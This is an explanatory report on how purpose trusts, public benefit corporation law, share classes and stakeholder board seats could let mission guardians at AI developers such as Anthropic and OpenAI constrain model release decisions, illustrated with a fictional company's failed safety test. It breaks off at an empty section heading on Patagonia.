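# Purpose trusts and stakeholder governance in AI companies: can they constrain release and safety decisions?

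## Who decides whether an AI model is released

Purpose trusts and stakeholder governance give people other than investors some control over a company. A purpose trust holds property, here a company's shares, to advance a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people. Stakeholder governance is a looser term for any arrangement under which directors must weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public alongside those of shareholders. Two leading AI developers use such arrangements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a purpose trust called the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect most of its board. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. Both bodies are mission guardians, meaning that they hold control rights over a company, are responsible for protecting its mission, and are not chosen by its investors.

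For the public, the value of a mission guardian depends largely on whether it can change a release decision, meaning a company's decision to train, deploy, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI model. Ordinary shareholders have also had a financial stake in this since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq.

### How authority runs in an ordinary company

In a typical American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as departing from this structure. A typical board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Executives make nearly all other decisions, including product launches. The board has the legal power to decide on a launch itself, but it meets only a few times a year and usually leaves launches to executives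 unless somebody raises the issue.

AI developers mostly make release decisions in the same way. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Stokel-Walker searched Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, and found no clear answer about who makes the final decision there. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board.

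Directors owe a fiduciary duty to the corporation and its shareholders. This is the obligation of anyone who manages other people's affairs to act for those people's benefit. For directors it has two main parts: care, which means they must inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty, which means they must not use their position to enrich themselves.

American judges enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors were trying to serve the company if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and acted in good faith. They do not then assess whether the decision was wise. A shareholder who sues over a bad decision must first show that one of those conditions was not met, and most such suits fail at this step.

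A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, sets the rules for who elects its directors. It also creates share classes, which are groups of shares with different rights. A share normally carries both a vote and a claim on the company's profits, but a charter can separate the two, as Anthropic's does. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a public investor's Class A share carries one vote and a financial stake, but all Class A shares together hold only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company made up of the seven co-founders, holds the other 50.1% and has no claim on profits. Business partners hold Class N shares, which carry a financial stake but no ordinary votes.

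Founders do well to settle how much control they will keep before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus contained no founder share, but a later draft added one, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add founder control seven years late and are now defending the attempt in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

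### A failed test three weeks before launch

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, worth $50 billion and with seven directors, plans to launch a model in three weeks. In six out of a hundred attempts, its testers get the model to give working help with breaking into a water utility's network, even with its safeguards on. Larkfield's frontier safety policy (its own written rules on the tests and safeguards required before training or release) allows only one in a hundred. A fix would take four months and cost $600 million in lost sales. The chief executive wants to keep the launch date and watch for misuse afterwards.

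If Larkfield is an ordinary company, she probably gets her way. The release decision is hers, and the company can grant an exception to the policy it wrote. Shareholders could elect a different board, but they will not hear of the test in time.

A structure meant to change that outcome can work in four ways: by changing the duty directors owe, by changing how directors are chosen, by giving someone a direct veto over the launch, and by setting what information a guardian receives beforehand.

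If Larkfield's board learns of the failed test, it can order the delay even under the ordinary duty to shareholders, because a director can honestly believe that a scandal would cost the company more than four months of sales. If a shareholder then sues over the lost $600 million, the business judgment rule will very likely defeat the suit. Under the same rule, a judge will also leave alone a decision to launch if the directors read the test report and take advice before voting. Turning Larkfield into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected, would make the delay easier to defend in the boardroom but would not compel it. Anthropic, which is a PBC, warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose even where that hurts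 near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported. That warning covers only what the directors may do, and whether they do it depends on who they are.

**Choosing the directors.** Now suppose a mission guardian can elect and remove four of Larkfield's seven directors. The guardian cannot cancel the launch or dismiss the chief executive itself. (NDTV Profit found the same limit on the powers of Anthropic's Trust.) It has to act through its four directors, and it needs all of them, because one defector turns a 4–3 vote for delay into a 4–3 vote for launch. If one of the four sides with the chief executive, the guardian spends the first week trying to persuade that director and the second removing and replacing him. In the third week, the new director reads the test report and the board votes to delay. If the chief executive refuses, the board can dismiss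 her. This works in theory, with perhaps two or three days to spare, but any slip means the model is released before the board can delay it. Larkfield could still withdraw the model if customers reached it only through the company's own servers, but not if it had published the weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy.

The power to pick directors therefore has most of its effect long before any particular test, when the guardian chooses people who would want to delay. It may fail if used in a hurry. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back four days later.

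A safety committee with a direct veto can stop a launch without replacing anybody. If it reads Larkfield's test report and votes no, the launch is stopped that day. The chief executive then has to persuade the committee to allow the launch, whereas without the veto the guardian has to assemble a majority to stop it.

But the wording of a veto matters a lot. If the committee only has a right to halt, it must act within the three weeks or the model can be released, whereas any delay blocks the launch if Larkfield needs the committee's prior consent. OpenAI's safety committee has a power to halt. Stokel-Walker reported that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and even stop the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. Executives therefore can't get around the committee just by loosening a threshold and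 declaring the test passed.

A committee with a veto must also be able to stand by it after using it. Larkfield's committee would spend four months telling colleagues that the product must wait, and would have to refuse again if the repaired model scored two in a hundred.

**Information.** The powers described so far work only if the guardian knows about the test. If Larkfield's testers report only to the chief executive, the guardian may first learn of the failure from a newspaper, too late for its board seats or veto to have had any effect. A quarterly board meeting may also come too late, since those meetings are much more than three weeks apart. A useful information right would have to give the guardian the full test report, directly from the testers, early enough to act on it.

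Suppose a guardian has only that right to information. It can send the report to every director. The launch may still go ahead, but the directors can no longer plead ignorance, which is one of the few failings for which judges hold directors to account. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak, on the allegation that they had set up no board-level system for hearing about food safety. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano has something like this right. He has been a director of the OpenAI Foundation since September 2026 and attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

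Outsiders have very little information of this kind. Ellen Aprill, professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law does not require it to publish much. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a committee quietly used its veto or never used it.

### Why founders give up control

The usual argument for these structures is that the harm from a bad release falls mostly on outsiders, while the cost of delay falls on shareholders. Suppose that launching Larkfield's faulty model carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and that the four-month fix would remove the danger. The expected damage is $1 billion, well above the $600 million cost of waiting, so delay is better for society as a whole. But shareholders can lose no more than the $50 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss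 from launching is at most $500 million, which is less than the cost of waiting and makes launching the better choice for them.

The conflict depends on the chance of disaster. Above 1.2%, shareholders would also want the delay because they could lose the whole company. Below 0.6%, waiting costs more than it saves for anyone. Between those thresholds, a board that serves only its shareholders' financial interests will launch when it should not. This range widens as the possible damage grows, because shareholders' losses are capped at $50 billion and outsiders' losses are not. With $1 trillion at stake, the lower threshold falls to 0.06%. Insurance might reduce the conflict by making the company pay for the risk in advance, but Anthropic has told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in International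 Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Shareholders' scruples may not stop a company from dropping its precautions, even when some shareholders could be harmed themselves. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's explanation. A bidder offers to buy the company at a higher price and plans to raise profits by dropping its precautions. A small shareholder dislikes the plan but knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells, as do thousands like her. Directors who expect such a bid drop the precautions themselves to deter it. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the same thing can happen without a bidder. Hart and Zingales called this process "amoral drift". Their remedies include protective charter provisions, shares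 with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power from shareholders.

Taking power from shareholders protects outsiders only if whoever receives it has both a reason to protect them and the means. *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), a brief from Open MIC, which campaigns for investor oversight, blames real-world harm from social media companies on founders whom investors could not check. At Meta, some investors asked for more care over children's safety, but the founder had the votes to ignore them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, after years of pushing back against shareholder activists who had tried to raise it at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

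Founder control is therefore distinct from a mission guardian, and the table below lists them separately. Anthropic has both. Its Trust's control of four of the seven board seats appears slightly limited. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that one of the four directors needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control. Meta's row could change because of a new challenge in the Court of Chancery, reported by The Legal 500, to a recapitalization meant to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control.

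| Developer | Legal form | Who holds most votes | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general shareholder votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven board seats) |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | For board seats, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director and owns 26% of the equity | OpenAI Foundation |
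| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half (2025) | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with a clear majority (2025) | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through shares with ten votes each | None |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Nobody; one vote per share, spread across many investors (2025) | None |

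## Duties to stakeholders, and board seats for employees and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under the law of Delaware, where most large listed American companies are incorporated. Delaware created the form in 2013. Sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law set the rules for PBCs, and a few phrases in those sections determine how far directors must go to protect outsiders.

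### What directors have to balance

Under the *Public Benefit Corporations* part of the Delaware Code, a company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit must be a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. It does not rank the three or limit how much of one a board may give up for another.

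The benefits AI developers have named are very broad. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found in the filings that Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, instead named humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

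Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model failed its safety test, could adopt Anthropic's wording and still be free to launch. Directors who want the four-month delay can argue that releasing the model is irresponsible, while those who want to launch can argue that a careful developer has to stay at the front of the field to have any influence over it, and that the delay would lose customers to a less careful one. Both groups may be sincere. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

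Under Section 365(b), a director's balancing decision, whichever way it goes, satisfies her duties to the company and its shareholders if she informed herself, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not count as a personal stake on its own. Under Section 365(c), without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware lets a company adopt a clause excusing its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director of a company with such a clause will therefore ordinarily pay no damages for striking a poor balance.

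At Larkfield, section 365(b) would protect a 4–3 vote to launch, provided the directors had heard from the testers first, or a 4–3 vote to delay.

The duty might compel a delay in an extreme case. If the model gave working help in 80 of 100 attempts, and every adviser expected an attack within weeks, a judge might find that no person of sound judgment would launch. But a judge would probably also scrutinize such a launch by an ordinary corporation, so PBC status adds little even there. The duty has a more practical effect on procedure, because directors who never asked for the test report can't claim to have informed themselves and so lose the protection.

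A company can write a stricter rule into its own charter. OpenAI has done so for safety and security questions, on which its board must consider only the mission, according to CNA. Without such a rule, the statutory duty permits a costly delay but does not require one.

### A report every two years

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore assesses the company against standards the board itself chose. CNA notes that the law requires no independent audit, though some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices. Section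 366 also lets a company commit in its charter or bylaws to reporting more often, publishing the statement, or using an outside standard.

The statement's timing is a bigger weakness for release decisions than the lack of an audit. Larkfield could launch its model, replace it and retire it before the next statement was due. Even an honest statement would reach shareholders too late to affect the launch, although it might embarrass the board into behaving differently next time.

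### Why a harmed bystander cannot enforce the duty

Suppose somebody uses Larkfield's model to attack a water utility and a woman in the town falls ill. The statute required the directors to balance the interests of people like her, but if she sued them for failing to do so, her suit would fail at once. Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct, and section 367 lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance. A paying user of the model is in the same position.

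She may still have a claim against Larkfield for negligence or for selling a defective product, as she might against any company. She would be seeking money for an injury that had already happened, not asking a judge to decide whether the board gave her safety enough weight.

To sue, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the stock or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. While Larkfield is private, a 2% stake is worth $1 billion. If it lists, $2 million in shares is enough. The gap is much wider at Anthropic, whose expected valuation before its listing was $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At that valuation, 2% would be worth $30 billion, while $2 million in shares would be about one part in 750,000 of the company. A university endowment could easily meet the $2 million threshold, and so could a handful of employees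 who pooled their shares.

Anthropic's listing has therefore made it much easier to get a case into court, but no easier to win one. The plaintiffs still have to overcome section 365(b), and most shareholders have little reason to pay lawyers to stop a profitable launch. The woman in the town couldn't solve her problem by buying shares afterwards. Delaware generally requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, to have owned shares when the board made the decision, and any damages go to the company.

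These limits explain much of the academic scepticism that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports. Stakeholders can't sue, and judges defer to directors when shareholders sue, so scholars doubt that PBC law can hold directors to account for sacrificing stakeholders' interests. Some also think the PBC form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who take stakeholders into account.

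### The first ruling from Delaware

Until July 2026, Delaware's judges had said almost nothing about the duties of PBC directors. That changed with a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The company ran short of cash in early 2025, according to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in urgent financing on condition that their existing debt be converted into shares. The deal raised their combined stake from around 25% to nearly 85% (*Delaware Chancery* (2026)). Investors sued the directors for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

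When the board of an ordinary corporation decides to sell control, *Revlon* duties, named after a 1986 case, require it to seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders, and judges review the sale process more closely than usual. In *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, decided on 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that he could not apply that standard to a public benefit corporation (PBC), because section 365(a) obliges its directors to balance other interests against price (Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026)). He dismissed every claim against the directors under section 365(b) (Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026)). According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the investors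 had not alleged facts that could overcome that section's protection. Cook left open whether judges might later apply a modified form of close review, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", to the sale of such a company.

The ruling matters to an AI developer that fears a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own the company. A PBC's directors can refuse such an offer, which weakens one cause of amoral drift, the fear of a bidder who would drop the company's precautions. But shareholders who want the money can still elect directors who will accept the bid, unless somebody else controls the board seats.

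*Drakes Landing* is weaker evidence about the other half of the duty. The plaintiffs were investors suing over their own losses, and the judge protected directors who had accepted a rescue. Nobody asked him to make a company give up revenue for the public's benefit. In *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz warned that the form is "not a free pass" and advised directors to keep a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests. Larkfield's board could follow that advice fully and still launch on schedule.

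### How a company leaves the form

It used to be hard to become a PBC. In 2013 the Delaware General Assembly gave appraisal rights to shareholders who opposed a conversion, which let them demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a judge. The original act also required the approval of 90% of the stock. Legislators soon lowered that threshold, and the 2019 Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* puts it at two-thirds. Giving up PBC status required the same vote. In 2020 legislators repealed both special votes. A company now adopts or gives up PBC status as it would make most other changes to its charter. The board proposes the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

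The easier rule helped companies that wanted to convert. Veeva Systems, a software developer that went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted in 2021. The online marketplace Etsy had decided against converting in 2017. CNA reports that Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one reason, while Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, attributes the decision to investor pressure. Both may be true, since a board under investor pressure has good reason to cite legal uncertainty.

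But a majority can also vote to drop benefit corporation status, and a company can give it up with little public notice, as Musk's AI company xAI did. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. The company committed to having a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. The change became public the following year, when CNBC reported on the company's filings with Nevada's secretary of state (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*).

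According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report, xAI never published an impact report. The summary also says that Musk's lawyer, in a suit against OpenAI, was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. If that is right, the status had so little effect on xAI's daily business that Musk's lawyer didn't notice it was gone.

xAI's exit doesn't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI could leave as easily. xAI was a private company under one man's control, in a different state. A listed Delaware company would have to put the change to a public vote, and a mission guardian may have a say in it. Nor is there any sign that the change altered a release decision. xAI began rolling out its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, while it was still a benefit corporation. What the episode does show is that the form gives no lasting protection against a controlling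 shareholder who has tired of it.

### The case against trusting directors' discretion

The best-known objection to stakeholder governance comes from two Harvard law professors, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They accept that companies harm outsiders but doubt that widening directors' duties to include other stakeholders will help, because it gives directors more discretion but no reason to use it for those stakeholders. Shareholders elect the directors, much of directors' and executives' pay comes in stock, and directors don't lose their seats for neglecting other stakeholders. Directors who answer in theory to several groups with conflicting interests can also justify almost any decision by citing the interests of one group, so the wider duty may make them less accountable to everybody.

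In 2019 more than 180 members of the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, signed a statement committing their companies to serve all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted the companies to ask who had approved the signature. Of the 48 that answered, 47 had not put it to the board. A chief executive who meant to change how the company weighed profit against other people's interests would probably have told the directors.

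With Kobi Kastiel, they studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). All were governed by state laws that let directors consider employees, suppliers and others when selling. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders, and often for benefits for executives and themselves, but won very little for anyone else. This study is the closest thing to a direct test of how directors use discretion to consider stakeholders. It may exaggerate the problem for a PBC, because those laws allowed directors to consider stakeholders but did not require it, and because a sale is unusual in that directors are about to leave and have no future dealings to protect.

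William Savitt, a corporate litigator, and Aneil Kovvali, a law professor, replied in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021). They argue that a wider duty demands no new skill, because directors already balance competing interests every day, including those of shareholders who want cash now and shareholders who will hold for decades. They also think it unfair to compare stakeholder governance in practice with an ideal of accountability that shareholder control doesn't meet either. Defenders of a wider duty can add that some directors care about outsiders, and that a duty to shareholders alone gives their colleagues a reason to overrule them.

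The defenders are right on this last point. At Larkfield, a director who already wants the delay can cite the PBC duty against a colleague who claims the law requires a launch. But Bebchuk and Tallarita are right that the duty gives directors who do not already want the delay no reason to change their minds, and neither Savitt and Kovvali's reply nor *Drakes Landing* supplies one. A company that wants a different decision has to change its directors or who chooses them.

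### Employees on the board

Germany has the longest experience of giving board seats to people other than shareholders, under a system called codetermination. A large German company has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board if the company has more than 500 employees in Germany, and half if it has more than 2,000.

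Employees with half the board seats still fall just short of control, because the chair has a second vote in a tie. Employees and shareholders choose the chair together by a two-thirds majority, but if they can't agree, the shareholders' side chooses alone. A neutral extra member breaks ties only in coal and steel, under a 1951 law.

If Larkfield were a German company with 3,000 employees, its supervisory board of twelve would have six employee members and six shareholder members. The chair's second vote would break the tie in favor of launch if all the employee members wanted to delay the model and all the shareholder members wanted to launch it. If one shareholder member sided with the employees, the board could delay the launch by 7–5, but only if the company had already listed model releases among the decisions that need the board's consent. The managers could then appeal to the shareholders'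 meeting, which can overrule the board with three-quarters of the votes cast. Employees with half the seats could therefore raise concerns and win over a shareholder member, but they couldn't stop a launch that the owners were determined to have.

Companies with employee board seats tend to be large, old and unionised, so simply comparing them with other companies reveals little about the effect of the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a German reform to make a better comparison. Until August 1994, most German stock corporations of any size had to give employees a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but not existing ones. The paper compares companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after, and finds that the seats increased investment in buildings and machinery and reduced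 outsourcing. They did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profits.

The results in Finland were similar. In 1991 it introduced employee representation in companies with at least 150 staff, and Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found in *Voice at Work* (2021) that employees were no less likely to quit and that their jobs improved slightly at most. Studies of boards split equally between employees and shareholders found larger effects. In Germany, E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider (2018) found that these boards protected skilled workers from layoffs when an industry slumped, and that the workers in effect accepted 3.3% lower wages in return. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that companies with equally split boards traded at a 31% discount to companies where employees had a third of the seats. That figure is less reliable, because the law requires equally split boards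 at larger companies, which may also differ in other ways.

*Shared Code* cites codetermination as a great success that AI companies could extend, and the better evidence on investment supports this. The fear that employee directors ruin a company looks exaggerated. However, none of these studies measured harm to outsiders, and the effects they found were mostly on investment and employees. At Volkswagen, employees held half the supervisory board seats and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the shareholder votes, yet in 2015 the company admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that could cheat emissions tests. The supervisory board may not have known about the software, in which case board seats did not give its members the information they needed.

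Employee directors at an AI developer might do better, because the testers who found the fault would be among their voters. But staff often own shares that would gain value from a successful launch. *Shared Code* concedes that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest when a relatively small group of them stands to earn so much. It still recommends giving committees of workers, including support staff as well as star engineers, a say in decisions that management usually makes. Its corporate example is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that went public in 2021 with a class of employee shares carrying ten votes each. Because the votes come with stock, they give employees more power as owners but don't help anyone outside the company.

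### Seats and vetoes for the public

*Shared Code* proposes a stakeholder council, a rotating group of outside experts and members of the public. The council could hold a board seat or work under contract, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Separate juries of specialists would score a model's results when it is unclear whether they are acceptable. One seat out of seven could have stopped Larkfield's launch only if the vote was already close, but it would have added a director who was independent of the chief executive and could ask for the test report.

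A golden share would be much stronger. *Shared Code* describes a version in which an outside organisation holds a single share with the right to pull an "emergency brake" after specific kinds of mission violation, which the company would have to define in advance. If Larkfield's list included releasing a model that had failed a test under its frontier safety policy, the holder could block the launch, unless executives first loosened the policy so that six in a hundred counted as a pass.

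In 2023, researchers proposed a more democratic holder for the golden share, a purpose trust run by a committee of the public. The share could outvote all others. Organisers could draw the committee by lot, as for a jury but with quotas to make it resemble the population, or stakeholders could elect it. The researchers also suggested a milder arrangement in which people drawn by lot would choose an oversight board from nominees put forward by, for example, state governors.

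Drawing members by lot would protect the committee from some of the pressure on directors, because its members would own no stock, need no future job in the industry and owe their seats to nobody. They would also know little about AI at first, so whoever briefed them would have a lot of influence, and three weeks would be far too short for a group that had not met before. Larkfield would need a standing committee that was already trained, with its own advisers and a right to hear from the testers directly. Elections raise the separate problem of who may vote. If the model's users vote, the voters will be people who want the product and may want it soon, while the townspeople who drink the water may never have heard of Larkfield.

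A deeper difficulty with both methods is that a faithful sample of the public might prefer the launch. A developer should want expert guardians if it believes it knows better than the public how dangerous its models are, and representative ones if it thinks nobody has the right to impose such risks without consent. *Shared Code* argues mostly from legitimacy and public trust, and these reasons support representation whether or not it leads to more caution.

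None of the main American developers has given employees or the public a reserved board seat or a golden share. Anthropic has a class of employee shares, Class E, but none of the seven board seats that Boston 25 News describes is reserved for staff or the public. Its trustees are chosen for their expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. OpenAI's Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and only shareholders choose directors at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

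Developers have been more willing to ask the public for advice. In 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in democratic input on the rules its systems should follow, and Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a model. Both exercises concerned how a model should behave, and neither gave participants power over whether to release it.

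*Shared Code* warns that a company that does not set up a trust early may struggle to do so later without upsetting powerful stakeholders. To create a golden share for the public, a listed developer would normally have to ask shareholders to vote away some of their own power. Founders with a majority of the votes could make that much easier, but they would also be giving up their own control.

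## How purpose trusts and special shares separate control from profit

A founder who gives up control must give someone else the votes. A friend could sell them, and investors might use them to elect directors who favour a launch. In a purpose trust, the trustees legally own the shares but may use them only for the purpose the founder wrote down, and nobody is entitled to the proceeds. For centuries, English and American judges would not have enforced such a trust.

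### Why a trust used to need beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. If the trustee of a child's inheritance spends it on himself, the child can sue. Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, explains that the common law, the rules judges built up case by case, required a beneficiary so that somebody could enforce the trust. Since 1601, English law has exempted charitable trusts from this requirement. These trusts benefit the public, and a public official, usually the attorney general in American states, can sue on the public's behalf.

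Some trusts had a purpose that was neither charitable nor for the benefit of a particular person, such as tending a grave or caring for a dog. Judges worried that nobody could enforce these trusts, that a purpose like "worthy objects" was too vague to check, and that the trust might never end. The rule against perpetuities, which limits how long people can tie up property after they die, usually counts from the lifetime of some living person, and a trust for tending a grave has no beneficiary whose lifetime could be used. Some judges struck these trusts down. Others allowed "honorary" trusts, in which the trustee could carry out the founder's wishes but nobody could force him to.

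The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, solved the enforcement problem by letting the founder or a court name someone with the right to sue the trustees. But it kept two limits that suit a trust for maintaining a grave better than one that owns a company. It suggested a 21-year limit on such trusts, and it let a judge remove any property the purpose did not need. Under a similar rule for pets, a judge reduced the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. A judge with that power might well question whether a safety purpose needs all of a $50 billion company.

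Delaware dropped both limits. Section 3556 of its trust law, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, allows a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", with or without a beneficiary. Oregon went further in 2019 by creating the stewardship trust, a ready-made design for trusts that own businesses, which Gary helped draft. The idea came from Organically Grown Company, an Oregon distributor of organic produce that had set up its trust under Delaware law in 2018 because Oregon's law was unsuitable.

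### The parts of a working trust

Larkfield, the fictional developer, could use a Delaware trust to hold its controlling shares. Its founder would first need a purpose clause. "To ensure that AI benefits humanity" would be valid but of little use in court, because it is as vague as the benefits that AI developers name in their charters. A judge could compare a clause such as "to prevent the release of any model that has failed a required safety test" with a test report. But a perpetual trust will outlast its tests, and the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) restricts changes to a trust's purpose. The founder would do better to state a lasting aim in the purpose clause and put the specific tests in a schedule that the trustees can update.

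She then has to decide who will choose the trustees after the first ones leave. Letting trustees choose their own successors keeps investors out of the decision, but it also excludes everyone else, and a small group of like-minded people may gradually adopt the company's view. At Organically Grown, employees, farmers, customers, investors and allied groups each elect members of the committee that directs the trust. An employee can vote only after three years at the company and a written test on its mission and governance.

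Delaware gives the founder a lot of freedom in choosing the enforcer. She can, for example, name her brother and give him the exclusive right to sue. People whose interest in the purpose goes beyond the general public's can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless she excludes that right. Anthropic's Trust, as designed in 2023, let the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders enforce it, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Those shareholders might sue to protect either the mission or their investment.

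Oregon is stricter about who may enforce a trust but gives enforcers little protection from dismissal. Under the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2598* (2019), a committee of at least three people directs the trustee and votes the shares. An enforcer may not sit on that committee or serve as trustee, and the committee must keep the enforcer informed. But the committee can dismiss the enforcer without giving a reason unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

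That power also weakens Oregon's rule on amendment. By default, the committee and the enforcers must agree unanimously to change or end the trust. If one of two enforcers objects, the committee can dismiss him and seek the other's agreement. If one of four committee members objects, the other three can remove her by a unanimous vote, which leaves the committee unanimous. The committee must use these powers to serve the trust's purpose, so a court might stop it, but a founder would be wise to write stronger protection into the trust's terms. In Delaware, unless the terms say otherwise, every serving enforcer must consent to a modification, or at least not object in writing. A purpose trust can last forever in either state.

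Even a determined enforcer could do little about Larkfield's launch. He can sue the trustees for betraying the purpose, but the suit would probably take months and the launch is three weeks away. The enforcer is useful mostly because the trustees know he can hold them to account afterwards. To stop the launch, the trustees need rights in the company, and those come from its shares.

### Patagonia's division of votes and money

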